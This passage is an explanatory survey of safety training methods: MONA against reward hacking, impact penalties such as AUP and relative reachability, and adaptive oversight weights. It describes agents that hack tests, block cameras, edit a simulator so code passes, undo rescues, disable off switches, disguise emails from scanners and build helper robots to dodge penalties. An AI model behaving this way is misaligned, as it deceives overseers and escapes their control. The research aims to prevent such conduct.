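where V is the total reward a policy can expect from state s onward. At each point the agent picks the step that would leave the expert best placed, which is at least as good as the expert's own choice. If the approval instead reflects the best possible policy, MONA finds a best possible policy too.

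But "best" here means the highest measured reward. In the camera task, an overseer who predicted the measured reward perfectly would approve of blocking the camera. The experiment avoided this because its approval came from an agent that pushed in only one box. More accurate prediction helps only if the overseer predicts what people want.

### Choosing the step size and the horizon

A step can be anything from one click to a week's work, and MONA offers no protection against hacks inside a single step. Its designers' advice, together with the camera results, suggests this procedure:

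1. Start with a natural unit, such as one turn of a conversation or one web request.
2. Ask overseers to judge steps of different sizes, and find the largest size they can judge accurately.
3. Estimate the smallest step that could do unacceptable harm by itself, and stay well below it.
4. Begin with a horizon of one step. If the agent can't do the task, try improving the approval first.
5. If that fails, lengthen the horizon a little at a time and check for reward hacking after each change.

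For the last stage, Farquhar and colleagues define a version called M-step myopia. The agent maximizes

E[r_I(t) + γ r_I(t+1) + … + γ^M r_I(t+M) + r_A(t+M+1)]

where r_I(t) is the immediate reward at step t and r_A(t+M+1) is the approval at the first step after the counted rewards. M is the number of further steps whose rewards count directly, and approval stands in for everything later. (In the camera experiments, which number the horizon differently, a horizon of 1 is MONA itself.) A coding agent whose tests run two steps after it writes a function could use M = 2 to learn from the test results.

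As with a scoring cap, rewards beyond the cutoff have no direct weight but can have an indirect effect. With M = 2, a reward at step 7 influences what the agent learns to do at step 5, and its behavior at step 5 affects the score for step 3. The authors expect this indirect effect to be less harmful than optimizing over the whole episode, but find it hard to predict.

A longer horizon doesn't always raise the total reward. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly. A short-horizon agent can also carry out the first half of a long hack if that half happens to earn a high reward.

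The right horizon depends on how many steps the easiest hack needs. When the researchers changed the camera task so that blocking the view took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. In real tasks nobody knows this number, and checking for hacks works only if people can recognize them. A designer could test the horizon with planted loopholes like Efroni's, each needing a different number of steps, but a real hack might need fewer steps than any of them.

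### Replacing exact approval with a learned overseer

The camera experiment calculated approval from a correct solution, which a real project wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this with an overseer that learned from examples. One simple model predicted the probability that a move would lead to the intended behavior, and another predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

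| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the original authors released, so they confirm the original results but don't replicate them. The third comes from Heath's own experiments, most of which used a single run for each setting.

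The agent with the learned overseer had roughly 650 times less training, so the drop from 99.9 to 11.9 percent may not be due to realistic approval. With more training, the agent might have caught up. Its zero hacking rate is just as hard to interpret, since in about 88 percent of cases it did neither the intended task nor the hack, and an agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to exploit a camera. Heath raises the same concern and suggests runs of about a million steps, which could show whether the agent becomes competent, starts hacking, or both.

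### Ngo's objections to myopic training

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes learning much harder without a clear gain in safety. An overseer who rates an action immediately has to predict its effects, while one who rewards results only has to recognize a good result. When an agent sends an email, for example, ordinary training can wait for the reply before rewarding it. Ngo thought that requiring people to understand the advantages of each move would have delayed the Go program AlphaGo by years or decades.

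Ngo also showed that any approval function has an equivalent reward function. If M(s, a) is the approval for action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, the reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

An ordinary agent that maximizes the sum of R over time chooses the same actions as a myopic agent that maximizes M at each step. In the coding illustration, careful tests have an approval of 8 and trivial ones 6. If γ is 1 and the best action at the next and final step has an approval of 5 either way, R is 3 for careful tests and 1 for trivial ones. Adding the 5 for the final step gives totals of 8 and 6, so both agents rank the choices the same way. An agent may therefore need long-term reasoning to do well under myopic training, because predicting approval can require predicting distant consequences.

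This is correct, but it requires a reward built specially from the approval. It doesn't imply that ordinary training would behave like MONA if given the same scores, and in the experiments it didn't. Years before the paper, Shah argued in a reply to Ngo that the practical difference lies in the effects of mistakes. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous strategy optimal, whereas a small error in approval usually makes one poor action look slightly better. Shah's example was a boat-racing program that learned to circle for points and never finish the race, which a person judging each action would not have approved.

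Ngo answered that a person giving rewards could have noticed it too. The two eventually traced their main disagreement to how overseers judge actions. If overseers can judge an action only by imagining its consequences and rating them, approval has many of the same weaknesses as reward. Shah thought people often rely on learned habits and rules instead, and that an overseer more capable than the agent could give useful approval on that basis.

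The other main dispute was about manipulation. Ngo imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favor of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the predicted propaganda and is swayed by it. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail avoids this influence. But that overseer would also struggle to guide work that depends on details, such as building a rocket, which requires knowing months ahead which bolts it will need.

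The dilemma is real for overseers who closely simulate the agent's future output, and the frozen-model experiment went wrong in that same situation. It is weaker when people can break the work into parts with known purposes. For example, an engineer can approve a bolt because it meets a specification, without imagining the finished rocket. Ngo's argument still mostly holds for a new kind of project that has no specifications.

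Ngo agreed that tampering can make the two kinds of training diverge, because an ordinary agent learns to return to situations where it can inflate its reward. He doubted that an agent would discover such tampering by accident. The coding and camera agents did discover simple forms of it, but the researchers had chosen tasks that made this easy. Ngo preferred to add some myopic supervision to a mostly non-myopic process, and M-step myopia is one way to mix the two.

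### Single harmful steps and unforeseen good ones

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. A chatbot can still gain approval by agreeing with the user, and an agent in the coding task sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this, but MONA did nothing to discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, provided that each step is small.

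A plan can also remain dangerous as a whole if the overseer misses the hazard. Every step in a plan to manufacture a new chemical may look useful to an overseer who doesn't know that the product is toxic. Because the method favors plans that make sense to the overseer, it is better at preventing strategies that nobody understands than at preventing dangers that nobody has thought of.

Even a perfectly run training process doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid hacks, because the steps that look best one at a time may happen to add up to one. A capable model might also develop goals that differ from its reward and choose an action that commits its later steps to those goals. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but the behavior might be a side effect of abilities that training does reward.

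The main drawback is that good strategies are lost when no overseer foresees them. In AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move baffled top players and at first looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rejected it. Ordinary training could find it safely because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is brilliant or exploits an error. A MONA agent can still suggest something new if it can explain why it should work, so the strategies lost are those that remain unconvincing until somebody tries them.

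### Whether to use it now

Farquhar and colleagues advised developers in 2025 not to train their current systems this way. Those systems were still weak, developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking, and the benefit did not justify the likely loss in measured performance. The researchers recommended better monitoring first, and using MONA only in special cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and the monitor might miss some.

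The MONA paper compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. If an agent learns to make money by sending malicious emails and loses reward whenever a scanner catches it, ordinary training can teach it to disguise the emails. Under MONA, disguising them earns no reward unless the overseer sees it as useful.

No laboratory appears to have announced that it trains its production models with MONA, although a company might use it without saying so. Part of the method is already common, because people who train chatbots often rate one reply at a time. When a reader of the blog post asked why companies hadn't adopted MONA for agents that use computers, Shah, who works at one, declined to speculate. He added that there was little serious reward hacking at the time, so most developers wouldn't want MONA yet.

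That advice was about much weaker models. The models of late 2026 handle longer tasks, so they have far more steps in which to prepare a hack. Testing whether the advice still holds would require comparing MONA with ordinary training on realistic tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. Shah said he wanted to see that comparison. His team had tried more realistic settings but struggled to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models, and its core members had since moved on to other projects.

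## Penalizing plans for their effects on the world

The overseer who reviews a plan and the designer who decides how plans are scored can both miss a danger that nobody has thought of. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that shutting down the internet would filter out spam, and that killing a patient would destroy the cancer cells. A designer could forbid such plans one by one, but a more capable planner would keep finding new ones. An impact penalty instead lowers a plan's score for changing the world, or for changing what people and machines can do in it, even if nobody foresaw the change.

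### Baseline, difference and weight

Every impact penalty needs a baseline to compare the world with, a measure of how much the world differs from it, and a weight that sets how much the difference matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total score for a step as

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1))

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, s_(t+1) is the state that follows, s′_(t+1) is the baseline state, d is the difference between those two states, and β is the weight.

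Because the penalty is soft, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for some damage. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, so a small penalty is enough to protect the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A hard limit on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also prevent the robot from making the omelette. To keep a huge reward from outweighing the penalty for terrible damage, Armstrong and Levinstein want the reward to have a maximum that is fairly easy to approach, while the penalty can grow without limit.

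### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein give their AI the utility function

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is the impact and μ is the weight. The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. To make that world a real possibility, the designers could send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't.

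Every action moves some atoms, so R has to ignore unimportant differences. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. If V_w is one combination of values for all these facts, the impact could be

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

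The AI only estimates the probabilities of the facts, so nobody has to measure them. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without predictably changing some of these facts. Unpredictable consequences don't count. For example, if the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a very close election, the effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction.

Because this formula takes the maximum, it can miss a large change that is spread over many combinations. Suppose that without the AI the world would end up in one of 1,000 equally likely combinations, and that the AI moves it to one of 1,000 others, also equally likely. None of the original combinations is still possible, but no single probability has changed by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001. Adding up the absolute differences and halving the total would give 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong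 and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one option, and say that softer versions might also work.

A penalty on an AI's impact also penalizes useful plans, because they affect the world. The simplest remedy is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty by comparing a world with the AI to one without it, where the same message appears in both. In the world without the AI, a random text generator could have produced the message. This discourages the AI from affecting the world in any other way, but it doesn't stop the message from containing a dangerous plan.

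A safer remedy is to compare only worlds in which the advice turned out well. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random program would recommend one if the AI never started. A year later, people announce whether the recommended stock beat all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce that it did, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening even without the AI. The AI can then make this result much more likely, but it still loses points if the world differs in other ways from one where the random program happened to pick the best stock.

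Armstrong and Levinstein also imagine two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One outputs the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each calculates its impact as if the other were switched off. Each expects the laser to miss, so neither expects to have any impact, but together they hit the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other.

### Measuring lost options

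Krakovna and colleagues measure which states of the world remain within reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97. A state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

A designer could penalize an agent for making it hard to return to the baseline state, but then breaking one vase would cost as much as breaking a hundred, since either makes a return impossible. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state:

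d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of possible states. Suppose a room contains three vases and nothing else that can change, so it has eight possible states. With γ = 1, breaking one vase puts four of the eight states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a penalty of 0.875. The measure distinguishes the two cases, but the first vase adds more to the penalty than the other two combined, and the penalty for breaking even a hundred vases would be less than twice the penalty for breaking one. It also gives all states equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from people.

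Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it never has to pursue, and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. R is the reward for the real task and λ is the weight. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter.

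The auxiliary goals do not have to include what people really want. Breaking an expensive machine in a factory makes many goals harder to achieve, so the damage is likely to show up even when the goals are chosen at random. In the experiments, five random goals were enough.

AUP also penalizes gains in ability. Suppose an agent expects people to switch it off but could avoid this by hiding in the factory. Hiding would make it better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also discourages beneficial changes. A planner would lose points for proposing a new bridge, for example, because the bridge would make many goals easier to achieve.

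### A small case worked by hand

Suppose a planner has to clear a rockfall from a mountain road. Blasting earns 10 points, and digging earns 7 because it takes longer. The auxiliary goals are to run a water mill below the road and to graze sheep on the slope. The table gives the best future score for each goal after each plan.

| Plan | Reward | Mill | Sheep | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
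| Do nothing | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Dig | 7 | 7 | 5 | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Blast | 10 | 2 | 2 | (6 + 4) / 2 = 5 |

The planner subtracts λ times the average change from the reward:

| Weight λ | Blast: 10 − 5λ | Dig: 7 − λ | Do nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 0 | Blast |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | Dig |
| 8 | −30 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |

The choice changes from blasting to digging at λ = 0.75, where both score 6.25, and from digging to doing nothing at λ = 7. Any weight between 0.75 and 7 leads to digging, which is the result people want.

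That range can vanish. If digging took so long that it earned only 1.5 points, its score would be positive only when λ was below 1.5, but blasting would then score at least 2.5. The planner would therefore do nothing at any weight above 2 and blast at any weight below 2. In general, the planner will choose the gentler of two plans at some weight only if that plan earns more reward per unit of impact. Digging originally earned 7 points per unit, but here it earns only 1.5, which is less than the 2 that blasting earns.

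Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein considered the same procedure and thought it unsafe. A designer could lower the weight a million times with no result, and the next reduction could skip the safe range and produce a dangerous plan. If no safe range exists, the first plan the designer sees will be dangerous. It helps that a planner only proposes its plan, since people can inspect it before anyone carries it out.

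### Three baselines and how each one fails

The choice of baseline hardly matters for the rockfall, which stays where it is if nobody acts. But when the world changes on its own, each of the usual baselines can give a planner a reason to do something harmful.

| Baseline | What the planner compares the world with | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the plan began | Stops changes that should happen |
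| Inaction | The world now if the planner had never acted | Undoes its own good results |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the planner had skipped only its latest action | Misses delayed harm |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the starting-state failure with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a customer, who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent designed to preserve the starting state takes the dish off the belt, even though its task has nothing to do with sushi.

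An inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts. But it creates another incentive when the task is to prevent something. In a second test, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt and break. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized on every step that the vase stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A medical planner could do the same by curing a patient who would otherwise have died, then arranging the patient's death.

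Stepwise inaction avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the vase would stay intact if the agent did nothing, so leaving it intact incurs no penalty. However, this method can miss delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact immediately afterwards, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage.

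Turner and colleagues show how large this error can be. Suppose people will switch off an agent unless it disables the switch within two steps, and an auxiliary goal earns one point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 points. But disabling the switch on the first step changes the attainable score by only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the second. The remedy is to simulate what happens if the agent disables the switch and if it waits, with no further action in either case. The agent stays on in the first case and is switched off in the second, so the penalty is about 250. This requires a model that can predict far enough ahead to include the harm.

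Doing nothing may also be a bad default. On a winding road, a driver who stops steering crashes. An agent penalized only for effects that differ from those of the crash receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. A surgical plan has the same problem if stopping halfway would kill the patient. "Keep following the road" would be a better default for the driver, but Krakovna and colleagues say such defaults are hard to define for every task.

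Stepwise inaction can also discourage repairs. If a plan starts a fire by mistake, the fire becomes part of the next step's baseline, so putting it out counts as a change.

### Whole plans and single steps

A planner that finishes its plan before anyone acts can calculate one penalty for the whole plan by comparing the final world with the world in which nobody carried out the plan. It can instead calculate a stepwise penalty for each action and add up the penalties. The two totals can be very different.

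Suppose workers move a fence to let a truck through and then move it back. If each move changes an auxiliary score by 2 points, the steps add up to 4, while the plan as a whole has no impact. When nothing changes by itself, the sum can never be the smaller of the two, since

|v_n − v_0| ≤ |v_1 − v_0| + |v_2 − v_1| + … + |v_n − v_(n−1)|

where v_k is the auxiliary score after k steps. Adding up steps therefore makes harmless temporary changes expensive. Scoring only the final result makes them free, but it also ignores harmful temporary changes, and it invites offsetting because rescuing a vase and then breaking it has no net impact.

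In a changing world, the sum of the per-step penalties can be much too small. One reason is delayed harm, and another is Turner and colleagues' SCALE term, which divides each penalty by what the agent could currently achieve. Suppose an agent gets ten chances in a row to double its resources, each lost if not taken immediately, and that auxiliary scores are proportional to resources. Ignoring discounting, taking each chance doubles the attainable score compared with skipping it, so the scaled penalty is 1 per step and 10 in total. But the agent ends up with 1,024 times the resources it would have had by doing nothing, so the scaled penalty measured over the whole plan is 1,023.

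A designer can reduce these problems by comparing the planned world with the untouched one at several points during the plan as well as at the end. This would detect the temporary damage and the accumulated resources. It would not stop offsetting, because breaking the rescued vase early would still mean the two worlds differ at fewer points.

Impacts also add up across planners. A thousand plans that each take 0.1 percent of a river's water have small impacts individually but would together drain it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and don't prove that there are no others.

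### Moving the impact into a helper

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve, but not what anything it builds could achieve. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* describes ways to exploit this gap. In one example, a robot has to press a blue button at the end of a corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and touching one gives the robot the power to teleport anywhere. The auxiliary goal is to press a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Moving closer to a square makes that goal easier and moving away makes it harder, so the penalty keeps the robot exactly two moves from the nearest square. The robot zigzags down the corridor and, as its designers intended, never gains the power to teleport.

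Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from materials nearby, and the second robot has no penalty of its own. The second robot walks to a glowing square and teleports to the blue button, while the first stays where it is. The first robot's penalty is zero because it is still two moves from a glowing square, even though a machine working for it has become extremely powerful.

The helper could also interfere with the first robot's auxiliary goals, which would normally produce a penalty. To avoid this, the robot can program the helper with a conditional rule. If the first robot starts pursuing an auxiliary goal on the next turn, the helper takes itself apart. Otherwise it pursues the main task without restriction. Calculating Q_i means imagining that the first robot switches to goal i, and in that imagined future the helper disappears. Therefore

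Q_i(s, build helper) = Q_i(s, ∅)

for every auxiliary goal, and building the helper costs nothing. The first robot never does switch, so the helper stays.

This assumes that the robot can build the helper in one action. Building a real helper would take many actions, and some of them might change what the robot could achieve. Armstrong considers this the most questionable part of the argument. He has shown that the trick works in some cases, and he expects a superintelligent agent to manage it in most others because nobody has proved it impossible. Another reply is that if building helpers is a good way to pursue the auxiliary goals, building one for a different purpose might change those goals' scores and trigger the penalty. The conditional rule seems to prevent this, provided the helper can take itself apart without wasting time or materials.

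One defender of AUP accepted that its formula can stop tracking an agent's real power, and called this the main open problem for impact measures. But he thought the problem came from how the formula represents power, and that a better definition might fix it. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares facts about the world, and a helper's actions change those facts as much as the AI's own actions do. However, it is difficult to choose which facts to compare.

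A plan that hires a contractor or starts a program already creates a helper, so a planner hardly needs to build a robot. Short plans can delegate their dangerous steps in the same way. A designer should therefore measure what everyone and everything involved in the plan could do afterwards, including any program it starts. That is much harder to predict than what the planner alone could do.

Critics have also argued that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and allow useful work all at once. The usual answer is to give up independence from human values, since a measure is still worthwhile if it is easier to specify than everything people value. This seems right, because the designer in the rockfall example had already used human values by choosing the mill and the sheep.

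### Early results in gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The planning agents had perfect models of their worlds and looked nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Doesn't trap a crate | Doesn't hit a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase | Doesn't block a pallet |
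|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, stepwise, losses and gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failures match the theory, including the agent returning the vase under both inaction baselines. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it also used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about AUP itself.

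The penalty weight λ also had a sharp upper limit, since agents never reached the goal when it was above 1. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1, so finishing scored 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each gridworld, and kept whichever produced the best behavior according to a score hidden from the agent. Their results show that a good weight existed in these tests, but a designer usually couldn't find one this way, because the search requires someone who can already recognize the harm.

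A gridworld of this kind has a few dozen states. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley presented a much larger test, a game with billions of possible states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the designers separately record how much it disturbs fragile green patterns. At the time, they wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in such large, changing worlds.

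In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) got AUP to work there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small network to compress each view of the game into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
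| Create cells | Higher | 28% as many |
| Create cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% as many |

The benefit varied between runs. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the same settings gave 98 percent of the unpenalized reward and just over half the side effects. The main comparison also tested agents only on the levels where they had trained. In the standard version, the penalty's weight rose to 0.1 during training. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

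The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty can't raise the best possible reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped the agents learn faster. A planner with a strong enough search would find the highest-reward plan without that help, so the penalty could only lower its reward or leave it unchanged.

These experiments also depend on a program that can observe all or a large part of the world's state. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that this requirement makes impact measures impractical for advanced agents in open-ended environments.

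### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid measuring the whole world by asking several overseers, such as weaker language models, to score each option. They also replace the fixed weight with one that changes as losses occur. A loss ℓ_t is a number from 0 to 1 that records how bad the chosen action turned out to be. The user sets a target α for the average loss. At each step:

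1. The main model proposes some actions and gives each a usefulness score U. One of the options is a safe default, a₀.
2. Each overseer i gives every action a score q_i. The penalty for action a is Δ(a) = Σ over i of |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.
3. The system takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ_t × Δ(a), and chooses the default if there is a tie.
4. Somebody observes the loss, and the system updates the weight:

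λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(ℓ_t − α)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.1 and a target of 5 percent, a full loss raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. So 19 harmless steps cancel one full loss, which corresponds to a loss rate of one in 20.

Overman and Bayati prove that after steps 0 to t,

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the default. The proof is short. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss equals α + (λ_(t+1) − λ₀) / (η(t + 1)), so losses can stay above the target only while the weight keeps rising. Once the weight reaches λ̄, the system chooses the default, which causes no loss, and the weight falls again. It can therefore never exceed λ̄ by more than one adjustment.

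The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it can take many steps to become useful. If λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and the target is 5 percent, the bound guarantees an average loss of at most 16 percent after 100 steps and 6 percent after 1,100.

Overman and Bayati tested the method in a text game, where the main model chose a character's actions and five weaker models checked for ethical violations such as harm or dishonesty. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

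| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safe default | 0% | 35.0 |

The 15 percent target removed about two-fifths of the violations with no loss of reward, while the 5 percent target lost most of the advantage over the default. In a second game, even the 15 percent target lowered the reward from 435 to 343, so the first game's reduction in violations without a loss of reward may not be typical. The system also had unusually good information in the test. A language model counted the violations in every option, and the option with the fewest became the safe default.

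In a coding test, the system chose among three patches (proposed changes to the program) for each of 300 real software problems. Some of the patches were harmful. Ten weaker models scored the patches, and the patch that had taken the least work was the safe default.

| Setting | Harmful patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
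| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the safe default | 0% | 12.0% |

The method met the 5 percent target. Compared with the default, it solved seven more problems out of 300 but accepted 15 harmful patches. That might be a reasonable trade if the harm is a slow web page, but not if it is a stolen customer database.

An adjustable weight is most useful when conditions change. In a gridworld where the number of animals in the agent's way rose and fell with the seasons, agents with a fixed AUP weight and an adjustable one caused harm on almost the same share of steps, 22.5 and 22.9 percent respectively. The agent with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the other, because it became more cautious as animals became more common, and less so as they became rarer.

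Whether the method prevents harm under a strong search depends on the overseers. If a harmful action is at most B points more useful than the default and its penalty is at least κ, a weight of B/κ is enough to prevent it. With B = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, that weight is 5. If a stronger planner finds a harmful action that looks almost the same as the default to every overseer, with κ = 0.001, the weight must be 500, and the system would then also reject nearly everything useful. The penalty applies even to a patch that all the overseers consider better than the default, because it measures the size of the difference and not its direction.

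### Unseen losses and rare catastrophes

The guarantee applies only to losses that people observe. If they notice one harmful result in five, the system will keep the noticed losses near 5 percent while the real rate is about 25 percent. Overman and Bayati show that delays also weaken the guarantee, because the bound grows by D/(t + 1) if reports can arrive up to D steps late. For a system that takes 100 steps a day and causes harm that takes a year to appear, this term is at least 1 throughout the first year, so the bound guarantees nothing during that year.

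The method also controls an average rate, which is the wrong quantity for a rare catastrophe. Multiplying the bound by the number of steps gives the total loss it permits:

total loss ≤ α(t + 1) + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

In the earlier example, the bound permits 11 full losses in addition to the 5 percent target. Even with a target of zero and a starting weight of λ̄, it permits one full loss. A company can learn from 11 bad patches, but a catastrophe that leaves no survivors would leave nobody to raise the weight. Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

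## Combining the limits on one request

A designer can apply several limits to the same planner and hope that each one catches what the others miss. Suppose an electricity company asks a planner to reduce outages on its grid. The central failure in this example comes from Marklund and colleagues, while the other plans and all the figures are hypothetical.

### A score that favors a blackout

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes improve its score but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

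Suppose the grid has five districts and 100 outages a year, 70 of them protective shutdowns. The planner's score is the number of outages it predicts its plan will prevent in the first year. The planner can combine any of these plans. For simplicity, assume that the effects of plans using only ordinary maintenance add up.

| Plan for all five districts | Outages prevented in the first year | Other effects |
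|---|---|---|
| Raise the safety thresholds | 60 | Lines may overheat and cause a wide blackout |
| Adjust sensors to read 10 percent low | 45 | The same |
| Let new software run the grid | 50 | Unknown |
| Replace faulty sensors | 20 | None |
| Trim trees near the lines | 15 | None |
| Postpone maintenance | 12 | 30 extra outages in the second year |
| Build a second main line | 0 | 25 fewer outages a year from the fourth year |

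Part of the problem is that the score counts outages, so a blackout that cuts off a million customers for a day counts the same as a shutdown that cuts off 2,000 customers for an hour. Suppose higher thresholds cause such a blackout in a severe heat wave, which comes once in ten years. The plan then prevents 60 outages a year and causes an average of 0.1, but it prevents only 120,000 customer-hours of lost power a year and causes an average of 2.4 million.

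Changing the unit would therefore reverse the ranking if the planner's model predicts the blackout. Suppose the company hasn't noticed the problem and keeps counting outages.

### Approved actions and a four-step cap

The company approves eight actions: inspect lines, trim trees, replace faulty sensors, adjust sensors up by 2 percent, adjust them down by 2 percent, move load to another line, do maintenance, and postpone maintenance. Each action applies to one district. A separate program rejects everything else, and the planner has no access to the simulator.

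This rules out raising the thresholds, editing the simulator and installing the new software. It also rules out two useful steps. One is building the second line, because nobody put construction on the list. The other is raising the threshold on a line that the company has rebuilt with thicker wire, where the old setting causes needless shutdowns.

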